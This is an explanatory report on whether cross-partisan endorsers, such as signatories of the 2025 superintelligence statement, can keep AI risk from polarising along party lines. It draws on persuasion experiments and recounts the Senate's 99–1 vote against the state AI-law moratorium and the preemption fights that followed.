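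The first experiment, with 290 respondents, included versions that left out the leaders' manner or the deal. Compared with those, the hugging raised people's rating of the other party by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The deal raised it by 0.01, which could easily be chance. In the second experiment, with 647 respondents, ratings were 0.04 higher after a warm encounter than after a hostile one, and again no form of compromise had a clear effect. This experiment had no neutral version, so some of the difference may be because the swearing lowered ratings.

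When the other party compromised on the border wall, respondents saw it as more moderate on that issue but did not like it any better. However, Huddy and Yair cite an experiment by Skytte in which members of Congress agreed or disagreed about air traffic control and offshore drilling. In that experiment, both agreement and civility reduced hostility. Immigration was becoming the country's most prominent political problem when Huddy and Yair ran their second experiment, and agreement may create more goodwill on subjects that people aren't already angry about.

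The results of a much larger study point in the same direction as Huddy and Yair's. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and many co-authors, compared 25 short online treatments on 32,059 American partisans. In one treatment, leaders from both parties endorsed democratic principles, while in another only leaders of the respondent's own party did. The table shows how these two ranked among the 25, with 1st as the most effective.

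| Outcome | Leaders of both parties | Leaders of one's own party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less animosity towards the other party's supporters | 21st | 19th |
| Less support for undemocratic practices | 4th | 8th |
| Less support for partisan violence | 2nd | 4th |

The leaders influenced opinion about what they endorsed but had comparatively little effect on how partisans felt about each other. A video of positive contact between partisans reduced animosity the most. Adding the other party's leaders seems to have slightly reduced support for undemocratic practices and violence, although differences of a few places in a ranking can be noise.

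The effects were also limited. On scales from 0 to 100, the best treatment in the study reduced support for violence by 2.8 points and support for undemocratic practices by 5.8. Support for violence already averaged only about 11, so it had little room to fall. Democratic principles are easier for rival leaders to endorse than a ban that some of the world's richest companies oppose.

### From party leaders to a list of names

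Like these treatments, a signatory list shows people from both sides backing a single demand. It can therefore give Democrats and Republicans each a signatory from their own party, which seems to produce most of the effect. The superintelligence statement also included eminent scientists. Flores and colleagues tested experts and political coalitions separately, so their results don't show whether combining the two works better than using either alone.

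But the names on the list are much weaker signals of a party's position. Respondents in the experiments read about House Democrats, Senate leaders or presidents, while Bannon and Rice hold no office and can't commit anyone else. Huddy and Yair chose party leaders for their story because people can dismiss an unusual member of a group as an exception.

In a joint-endorsement experiment, both parties' leaders are on the same side, but in October 2025 some of Trump's advisers were attacking the statement that Bannon had signed. For Republicans who followed the argument, this was closer to the cross-partisan version of the energy law experiment, with people they might trust on both sides. That may have reduced the influence of party on their views, but it can't have worked like an endorsement from Trump.

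Survey respondents also saw every endorsement the researchers intended, while headlines about the 2025 statement left Rice out. If Lacy is right that people respond only to their own party, the omission did not reduce support for the campaign among Republicans, but it left Democrats without an endorsement from their own party.

The policy experiments also measured opinion immediately after a single reading. Partisan sorting takes years, during which each side hears new arguments and new leaders take positions. An effect of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale could fade within days, or it could grow if early agreement kept politicians from taking opposite sides.

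None of these experiments concerned AI, and most concerned subjects the parties had already fought over. The pandemic is the closest match, because the disease was new and people had no existing opinions about lockdowns. Party labels still divided them within months, so the novelty of superintelligence is unlikely to prevent a partisan split once party leaders speak up. A direct test would show people the 2025 statement with no names, with Bannon's alone, with Rice's alone, with both, or with only the scientists'. Comparing each version with the unsigned one would show how a mixed list affects support, and whether any narrowing of the gap came from Republicans becoming more supportive of a ban or Democrats becoming less so.

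## Do people follow an unexpected messenger from their own side?

In experiments, Republicans who hear a fellow Republican defend an unexpected view often move towards it, but usually by only a few percentage points. The messengers who moved them were mostly elected politicians, former officials or Trump, who have more influence in the party than most people on the superintelligence list. The experiments covered climate science, vaccines, immigration and the 2020 election. None was about AI, so any conclusion about Bannon or Beck is an inference from other issues.

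### Republicans on climate and elections

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether it matters who corrects a false claim. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and had them read a short article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. One group read only the article, while the others also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

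*Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes two researchers' pilot with 970 people and main experiment with 1,338. Republicans and independents responded most to a correction from a Republican politician, which moved opinion on whether climate change is serious by as much as 15% more than the scientists' correction did. Democrats also accepted the science more readily from a Republican politician than from a Democratic one, so an unexpected endorser can persuade one side without losing the other.

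The researchers suggest in UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* that Republicans were persuasive partly because taking this position was "potentially costly behavior." Robert Inglis, the South Carolina congressman, lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. A visible sacrifice adds persuasive value in much the same way in Lupia and McCubbins's model. By that standard, Bannon, who faces no primary, risked little by signing, and a serving Republican senator would risk much more.

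The climate result may overstate the effect. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that such corrections have limited effects.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative messengers in a real advertising campaign. For a month, they showed online videos to conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts, Missouri's second and Georgia's seventh (Good Morning America, *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*). The speakers included evangelicals and retired members of the military (The Journalist's Resource, *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*). The researchers surveyed 1,600 residents before and after the campaign. *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate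 change* (2021) reports that Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points.

That change is small compared with the partisan gap. Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* cites earlier research in which 83% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans wanted the president and Congress to give global warming a high priority. Goldberg and colleagues, quoted in The Journalist's Resource, also warned that a change in basic beliefs does not always lead to support for a policy. Some Democrats also found the videos convincing, which helps the cause but does not narrow the gap.

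Of the speakers in all the experiments, these most closely resemble some of the less famous people on the superintelligence list, such as Admiral Mullen and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. But the campaign tailored the message as well as the speaker, so its results can't show how much the speaker contributed. By contrast, Mullen's name appears on the list without any explanation of why a retired admiral is worried.

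The 2020 election is a harder test, because Republicans who defended the result were contradicting Trump. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites a post-election survey in which 64% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats lacked confidence that the election was fair. In *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections* (2023), Clayton and Willer showed 2,101 Republican voters either real statements by Republicans defending the result, similar statements by Democrats, or nothing about the election. The Republicans quoted included George W. Bush, Senator Susan Collins and William Barr, Trump's former attorney general.

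Voters who read the Republican statements were five percentage points more likely than voters in either of the other groups to call the election legitimate, and six points more likely to trust the electoral process. Clayton and Willer (2022) report in *Why the January 6 hearings could be a game changer* that these voters also estimated that a larger share of Republican politicians accepted the result. Their estimates correlated with their own views, which suggests that they were revising their view of the party as well as listening to Bush or Barr. The statements did not significantly reduce support for the Republican Party, though the researchers were less sure that individual candidates could safely make such statements.

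If opinion on AI works the same way, a campaign would do better to recruit ten Republican members of Congress than one famous broadcaster.

Republican speakers can also fail to persuade their own side at all. In February 2021, weeks after the attack on the Capitol, researchers showed about 660 Trump voters one of three videos. In two of them, Arnold Schwarzenegger, the former governor of California, or Mitch McConnell, the party's leader in the Senate, defended democratic norms. In the third, Ronald Reagan praised space exploration. The Reagan video raised support for spending on space, but the other two did not change any measure of commitment to democracy. A Republican could evidently persuade these viewers, but not on a subject that had filled the news for weeks. This is some reason to recruit Republican speakers on AI before the arguments become that familiar.

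### Does the messenger need standing with the audience?

*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) separated the effect of a speaker from the effect of the words in an experiment on immigration involving more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats around the 2020 election. Trump and Barack Obama had each given a speech that welcomed immigrants in some passages and promised tougher enforcement in others, so the researchers could play real excerpts of both kinds from each president. Other participants heard an actor read the same excerpts without being told whose words they were, and a control group heard nothing.

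The presidents' recordings moved beliefs by roughly 2% to 8% in the direction of the speech. In nearly all cases, most of that movement also occurred when the actor read the same words. Knowing who was speaking increased the effect only when a president departed from his party's usual line and the listener belonged to that party. This happened with Republicans who heard Trump's welcoming passage and Democrats who heard Obama's tough one. In those cases, the speaker's identity accounted for 44% to 60% of the movement. Such speeches narrowed the gap between the parties' beliefs by about 30%, and the researchers attribute half of that reduction to the speaker.

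Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a formula that follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose someone reads an anonymous message and then learns who wrote it. The change in the reader's belief is:

(1 − chance the reader had already given to that author) × (belief if that author wrote it − belief if someone else did)

The first part measures surprise, and the second measures how reliable the reader thinks the author is compared with other possible authors. Because the formula multiplies them, a surprising endorsement from someone with no credibility has no effect. The next table uses invented figures for a Republican who has read an anonymous warning that nobody could control a superintelligence.

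| Author | Chance the reader had given to this author | Belief if this author wrote it | Belief if someone else did | Effect of learning the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted, unexpected | 5% | 60% | 40% | up 19 points |
| Trusted, predictable | 80% | 60% | 40% | up 4 points |
| Unexpected, no more reliable than others | 5% | 40% | 40% | none |
| Unexpected, distrusted | 5% | 30% | 40% | down 9.5 points |

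The results support Sunstein's account of surprising validators better than Calvert's account of biased advisers. If Calvert were right, Obama's tough passage should have impressed Republicans, since a Democratic president had little partisan reason to say it. But it affected them no more than the actor's reading did. The climate experiment supports the opposite conclusion, since Democrats there responded more to Republicans than to their own politicians. Perhaps accepting climate science raises a Republican's standing with Democrats.

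A messenger can have standing without being an expert. In 2021, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues asked unvaccinated Republicans whose advice on COVID-19 vaccines they had a great deal of confidence in (*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, 2023).

| Source of advice | March–April | August–September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump | 39% | 40% |
| Their own doctor | 35% | 23% |
| The scientific community | 16% | 11% |
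| Anthony Fauci, the White House's chief medical adviser | 14% | 11% |
| Joe Biden | 10% | 8% |

Two survey experiments suggest that this trust made unvaccinated Republicans more likely to say they would get vaccinated. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts about it, or neither. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than those who saw neither video to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* found that an endorsement from prominent Republicans raised unvaccinated Republicans' vaccination intentions 5.7% above those of a neutral control group and 7.0% above those of a group given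 an endorsement from prominent Democrats.

Larsen and colleagues tested whether people would actually get vaccinated. They made a 27-second video from clips of Trump recommending the vaccine in a Fox News interview. In October 2021 they spent nearly $100,000 showing it as a YouTube advertisement in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from those that leaned towards Trump and had vaccinated fewer than half their residents. About 6 million people saw it.

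On average, each of those counties recorded about 103 more first doses than it otherwise would have, or roughly 104,000 across all of them. That would be about one extra vaccination per dollar of advertising, which is very cheap. But if the video had no effect, chance alone would produce an increase that large about one time in ten. The evidence was weaker still when the researchers looked at vaccination rates and gave more populous counties more weight. They also can't tell whether the unexpected messenger made the difference, because they didn't test an equally good advertisement without Trump.

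The response seems to have been larger where Trump was less dominant. Counties that had given Trump less than 69.4% of the vote in 2016 each gained about 259 more vaccinations than counties above that share. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in the most conservative places faced the strongest pressure from neighbours not to get vaccinated. If so, even a party's leader may be unable to persuade people whose friends have already made up their minds. Crowds of Trump's keenest supporters had booed when he recommended the vaccine at events that autumn.

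The evidence suggests that a Republican messenger on AI needs standing with Republicans, and that being unexpected isn't enough. Bannon and Beck have that standing with their own audiences, but it is much less certain that they have it with Republicans who don't listen to them. Afrouzi and colleagues deliberately tested only one leader from each party, so their results don't show how far the effect extends to less prominent figures.

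### Endorsers who put other people off

An endorser who is highly respected on one side may not be on the other. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, about two-thirds of Americans in the control group of *Endorsements vs. information* said they would take one. Reading that Trump endorsed a vaccine reduced that share by about nine percentage points and split people by party. Fauci's endorsement raised it by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. When people saw both endorsements, Trump's no longer lowered the average, and the party split disappeared.

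Trump's support hurt the case for COVID-19 vaccination among the public as a whole in 2020, but probably helped it among unvaccinated Republicans in 2021. A campaign therefore has to decide whose opinion it needs to change before it can tell whether a particular endorser will help.

*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* also found some backlash against Democrats. Republicans who saw the Democratic endorsement were less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated than those who saw the Republican one or neither. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the political scientist Stephen Nicholson found that endorsements by presidential candidates pushed away the other party's supporters without persuading their own.

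Lacy, by contrast, found no reaction against the other party's leader in the pipeline experiment. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* describes dozens, perhaps hundreds, of survey experiments on party positions, and concludes that on average people move towards the party they prefer and away from the other. Lacy's result may be an exception because so few people had strong feelings about the pipeline.

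If Bannon does put some Democrats off, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose names appeared beside his, might offset the damage, as a non-political expert did for a polarizing politician in the 2020 result. But that depends on readers noticing the scientists, and on Republicans trusting computer scientists more than they later trusted Fauci.

### What happens when the party's leader says the opposite?

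Clayton and Willer's experiment shows that less influential Republicans can partly counter Trump, but not that they can match his influence. Clayton and Willer also describe an experiment in which Trump supporters who repeatedly saw his tweets attacking the integrity of elections lost confidence in elections and became more likely to think they were rigged. Barr and Bush were trying to repair damage that Trump had done over months and was still doing.

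Party leaders can also move their supporters towards unfamiliar positions. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* builds on a 2019 experiment by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, and tests how people respond when they learn that Trump holds a liberal or a conservative position. Respondents moved towards Trump's position. Republicans who considered an issue personally important resisted more when Trump took the liberal side and followed him more closely when he took the conservative side.

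This is awkward for campaigners who want Republicans to care more about AI. Republicans have traditionally opposed regulation, so if the finding carries over to AI, those who come to see the issue as important might become more responsive to a president's attack on a ban. Caring about AI would keep them behind the ban only if they saw it as the conservative position, perhaps as a way to defend family or religion against technology companies.

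Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) offer more encouraging evidence in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021, the researchers surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden in 2020. Each gave an opinion on five of 24 policy issues, including tariffs on Chinese goods and the death penalty. Before answering, respondents saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. The researchers had written 48 such arguments.

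One argument against waterboarding cited a 2014 Senate report that such interrogation techniques, which Trump had endorsed, rarely produced reliable intelligence. The researchers expected Trump voters who knew his position to resist the argument. But respondents treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and gave weight to both, Rand and Tappin explain in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). The arguments worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis with additional checks and got the same result.

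As an invented example, suppose half of Republicans support a ban on superintelligence, Trump's opposition alone would cut that to 40%, and a good argument alone would raise it to 55%. If party loyalty blocked the argument, support among Republicans who encountered both would be 40%. Tappin and colleagues' findings suggest the argument would still add its full five points, bringing support to about 45%, which is below the original 50%.

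The survey also gave arguments a better chance of persuading people than they usually have in politics, because respondents saw their leader's position without the justifications that partisan media would normally supply. If Trump attacked a ban, conservative hosts would quickly argue that it would hand victory to China, and the campaigners' argument would have to compete with theirs.

Campaigners may therefore be putting too much effort into collecting names and too little into giving reasons. The arguments Tappin and colleagues tested came with evidence, and Afrouzi and colleagues found that what was said usually mattered more than who said it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is too short to argue its case, so its power to persuade depends mostly on who signed it. A Republican signer who explained the danger on conservative television would give viewers reasons, which seem to persuade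 people even when their party's leader disagrees.

### How long do the effects last?

Most of these experiments measured opinion within minutes, but the vaccine advertisement study tracked vaccinations for weeks. The estimated number of extra vaccinations was small at first, grew near the end of the campaign and peaked during the following two weeks. It then declined, and the estimates became too noisy to interpret. Some counties reported late, so the exact timing is uncertain.

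A person vaccinated on Trump's advice stays vaccinated even after forgetting the advice. Likewise, if Bannon's name prompts a Republican to sign a petition or a senator to cosponsor a bill, it has been useful even if its effect on their opinion soon fades. Keeping millions of voters from dividing by party over AI risk for several years would require a more lasting effect.

In September 2025, Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each choose a political issue, describe their position on it, and discuss it briefly with an AI chatbot (*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 2026). The chatbot was randomly assigned to present itself as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant. It was an unexpected messenger if it claimed the participant's party but disagreed, or claimed the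 other party but agreed. The researchers followed participants for at least four weeks.

The researchers measured affective polarization by how warmly participants felt towards each party, and asked where they thought each party stood on the issue. The table compares the unexpected chatbots with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed.

| Chatbot | Affective polarization (average beforehand 47.5) | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue (average beforehand 49.5) | Participant's own position |
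| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own party, disagreed | down 3.1 points | down 4.6 points | no clear change |
| Other party, agreed | down 5.3 points | down 9.6 points | no clear change |

Talking to an agreeable chatbot from the other party reduced affective polarization mainly by making people feel warmer towards that party. When their own party's chatbot disagreed with them, polarization fell mainly because they felt cooler towards their own party, which is a less attractive way to reduce it. Participants also found the unexpected conversations less satisfying.

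Every group had a conversation, so we can't tell how these chats compare with doing nothing. Even a chatbot from the other party that disagreed reduced affective polarization by about three points, perhaps because the researchers had told it to stay civil. That effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

Readers of the superintelligence list are in a similar position to these participants. When Bannon signs, a Republican who opposes a ban sees an ally disagree with them, while a Democrat who supports one sees an opponent agree. These results suggest that his name might make the Democrat think slightly better of Republicans but wouldn't change the Republican's mind about a ban. But a chatbot with a party label has no reputation or following, so the experiment is a poor guide to how far a real political figure could change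 someone's mind.

Nearly all the effects had disappeared by the follow-up survey, which 1,627 participants completed. The exception was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their own position, by 3.9 points compared with 5.4 immediately after the conversation. If the same happened with AI, a Republican who disliked the ban would lose any softer feelings towards Democrats but remember that some Republicans wanted the ban. That could help keep the party's position unclear, which is one purpose of a mixed list.

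Facts may have a longer-lasting effect than a brief encounter with a messenger. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* reports that information had a durable effect on beliefs about one of the most partisan subjects in American politics.

Repetition may also help. Clayton and Willer expected continued coverage of Republicans defending the election to have a larger effect than the few minutes of reading in their experiment, and Trump's tweets did their damage through repeated exposure. People who signed in October 2025 and said nothing more about AI had probably stopped influencing most readers by the end of that year.

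## Why did the Senate vote 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws?

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a clause from President Trump's budget bill that would have pressed states to stop regulating AI. The clause's opponents ranged from Steve Bannon on the right to Bernie Sanders on the left. The vote is probably the biggest win in Congress so far for a cross-ideological coalition on AI, but the tally makes agreement look much wider than it was. A day earlier, a milder version of the clause had seemed likely to pass.

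The clause was an attempt at *preemption*, in which a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Congress had preempted state laws before, for example when it set uniform trucking rules in 1994. It had never really done so without replacing them with a federal rule, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. The House task force on AI floated preemption that December, but only alongside a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said in February 2025 that Congress can't "preempt something with nothing". He later became a leading supporter of the clause, even though it included no federal standard to replace the state laws.

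### From the House to the Senate floor

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to the budget bill in committee. Fortune (2025) said the move surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, had proposed the ban. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* reports that he later conceded its backers had not done enough to sell it to other Republicans. The House passed the bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

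Republicans were using *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget from such bills, as the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy explains. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state that accepted part of a new $500 million broadband fund would have to stop enforcing its AI laws and would put at risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme.

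The Senate parliamentarian, who applies the Byrd Rule, accepted this arrangement. Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide, told Obsolete he was shocked. He was by then lobbying against the clause for the Future of Life Institute.

The broadband condition made the clause a bigger threat to Republican states, which tend to be more rural and have smaller budgets. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from the existing programme, but the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and only 0.3% of New York's.

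By late June the moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, led the governors. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it, according to The Markup. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress did too, as Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's office noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

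The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) listed four Republican senators among the most determined opponents: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. With all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they would have 51 votes, just enough to remove the clause. Campaigners still worried that John Thune, the Republican leader, would restore it in a final amendment and pass the amendment on party lines.

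On Sunday 29 June Blackburn made a deal with Cruz to shorten the proposed ban from ten years to five and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Those exemptions were meant to cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped the deal would persuade Cruz to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

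The deal lasted less than a day. That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued in an analysis that the exemptions might not work. Even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, which gave companies an obvious way to challenge it in court. On Monday advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. Davis had already gone on Bannon's show to attack the clause as "AI amnesty", according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

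Late on Monday Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the whole clause. Cruz gave up and voted for the amendment too. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against.

### What the 99 votes meant

The operative text of the amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell was just "Strike section 40012", so a senator could vote for it without endorsing any state law, federal rule or view about the dangers of AI.

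Neil Chilson, who had argued for the moratorium at the libertarian Abundance Institute, said Republican leaders had planned a 100–0 vote because they knew they had lost and needed to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill. Zvi, who quotes this account in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, had first assumed that senators rushed to join the winning side once it was politically safe, but he accepted Chilson's explanation. Chilson had an interest in playing down the defeat, but his account explains why Cruz voted against his own proposal. Cruz also said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

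The vote would probably have been close if senators had followed their own views of the clause. The Democrats and the four Republican opponents had 51 votes. Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, helped offer the amendment, and two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had expressed concerns. If all three had joined them, the count would have been 54–46. Later that day the Senate split 50–50 on the budget bill itself, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie.

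The opponents also wanted different things. The table draws on statements quoted in several news sources, including *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) and The Dallas Express. It also draws on two collections that the Commerce Committee's Democrats published, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

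| Opponent | Stated objection |
| --- | --- |
| Marsha Blackburn | Technology companies could exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" |
| 17 Republican governors | States would lose the power to protect their citizens |
| 40 attorneys general | States could not act on deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms or automated phone scams |
| The Teamsters' president | Harm to communities and workers |
| Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide | Chatbots that groom children and encourage suicide |
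| Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety | Loss of state protections on self-driving vehicles |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights and "the rise of the machines" |

Some Republicans also objected for practical reasons. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that they valued AI laws their own states had passed and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk.

Blackburn did not oppose preemption in principle, but she said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" of its own, such as her child safety bill. Greene didn't want Washington to override the states at all. Both opposed the moratorium in 2025, though Greene, as a House member, had no vote in the Senate. A bill that combined strong federal rules with preemption could easily divide them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI,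 made a similar point in *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*. She said it was much easier for everyone to agree on what they didn't want than on what they did.

### How far did catastrophic risk matter?

Fear of catastrophe played almost no part in the public argument. Zvi, who worries about human extinction from AI, wrote that hardly anyone had mentioned such risks aloud except the podcaster Joe Rogan. Greene also raised them, writing that she was "not voting for the development of skynet" and that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. But she framed her objection mainly as a defence of the states.

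People who worry about catastrophe contributed a good deal behind the scenes. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI with much of the coalition-building and campaigning, and doubts that Blackburn would have changed her mind without them. Encode's statement in the Senate Democrats' collection is about deepfake pornography and fraud, and doesn't mention catastrophe.

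Transformer therefore calls the result a win for opponents of the technology industry, and not particularly for AI safety. It notes that Blackburn accepted the deal when she thought children and musicians would be protected, and withdrew when she learned that they might not be. In its view, the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium that blocked only state rules on extreme risks, such as those in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

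The bet is reasonable but could fail. Hawley, Paul and Johnson might have opposed the narrower version too, and with a united Democratic caucus they would have had 50 votes, one short of the majority needed to remove it. But Democrats might not have stayed united, since Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had opposed SB 1047. The narrower clause would also have lost many of its other opponents, because a bereaved parent, a country musician and a road safety group would have had little reason to fight for rules about extreme risks.

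Campaigners disagree about what to learn from this. Zvi thinks people trying to stop a bad bill can fairly use every objection to it, including ones they care little about, but people trying to pass a good bill should lead with their real reasons. One reader of his post concluded nearly the opposite, that anyone who wants to pass a good bill should add things other groups care about and build a giant coalition. The 2025 vote doesn't show who is right about passing bills, because the campaign only had to get a provision removed.

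### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In late November 2025 Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always has to pass. Neither chamber's version had contained it, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* (Americans for Responsible Innovation). On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. Lawmakers had refused to include it despite a pressure campaign by the administration, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) noted. This defeat might matter more than the first, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

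Trump then acted without Congress. In December he signed an executive order directing his administration to list objectionable state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge. States with such laws could lose broadband funding, which Cruz had also used as leverage. In a letter the month before, Doris Matsui, a Democratic congresswoman from California, had called a leaked draft of the order an unprecedented attempt to strip states of their power to protect residents from AI (Matsui, 2025).

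The order also directed officials to propose a federal law. The White House published its proposal in March 2026, covering seven areas from child protection to preemption, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. It would have shielded AI developers from some lawsuits and created no new regulator. The technology industry liked the proposal, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that it could fail for lack of consensus.

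Later drafts offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would preempt state laws for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption applied to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. An AI safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

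In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that went further. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft may be the AI safety bill that Cruz was then negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A campaigner who cares mainly about catastrophe might gladly give up state laws for those federal powers, but a governor who cares mainly about states' rights probably would not.

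No vote followed, and in mid-September St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that none was expected soon. By the end of the month, Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on electricity costs before the midterms, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described a revised bill from Trahan that would leave stronger state laws in force, which suggests that Democrats' objections to preemption had some effect.

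| Date | Vehicle | Outcome | Party split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | House budget bill with a ten-year moratorium | Passed by one vote | Almost entirely on party lines |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate amendment to remove the moratorium | Passed 99–1 | 52 Republicans and the whole Democratic caucus for; one Republican against |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate budget bill without the moratorium | Passed 51–50 | Three Republicans and the whole Democratic caucus against |
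| December 2025 | Annual defence bill | Leaders left preemption out | No recorded vote on preemption |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Trump signed it | No vote needed |
| March 2026 | White House legislative proposal | Congress did not act on it before the midterms | No recorded vote |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | House Democrats rejected it | One sponsor from each party; no recorded vote |
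| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Stalled before the midterms | No recorded vote |

The 99–1 vote is therefore the only one in the table on preemption alone, and leaders arranged it to hide how senators were divided.

### What do voters think of preemption?

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and published the results in January 2026. The national sample included extra respondents from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report that 62% of voters wanted state governments to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home.

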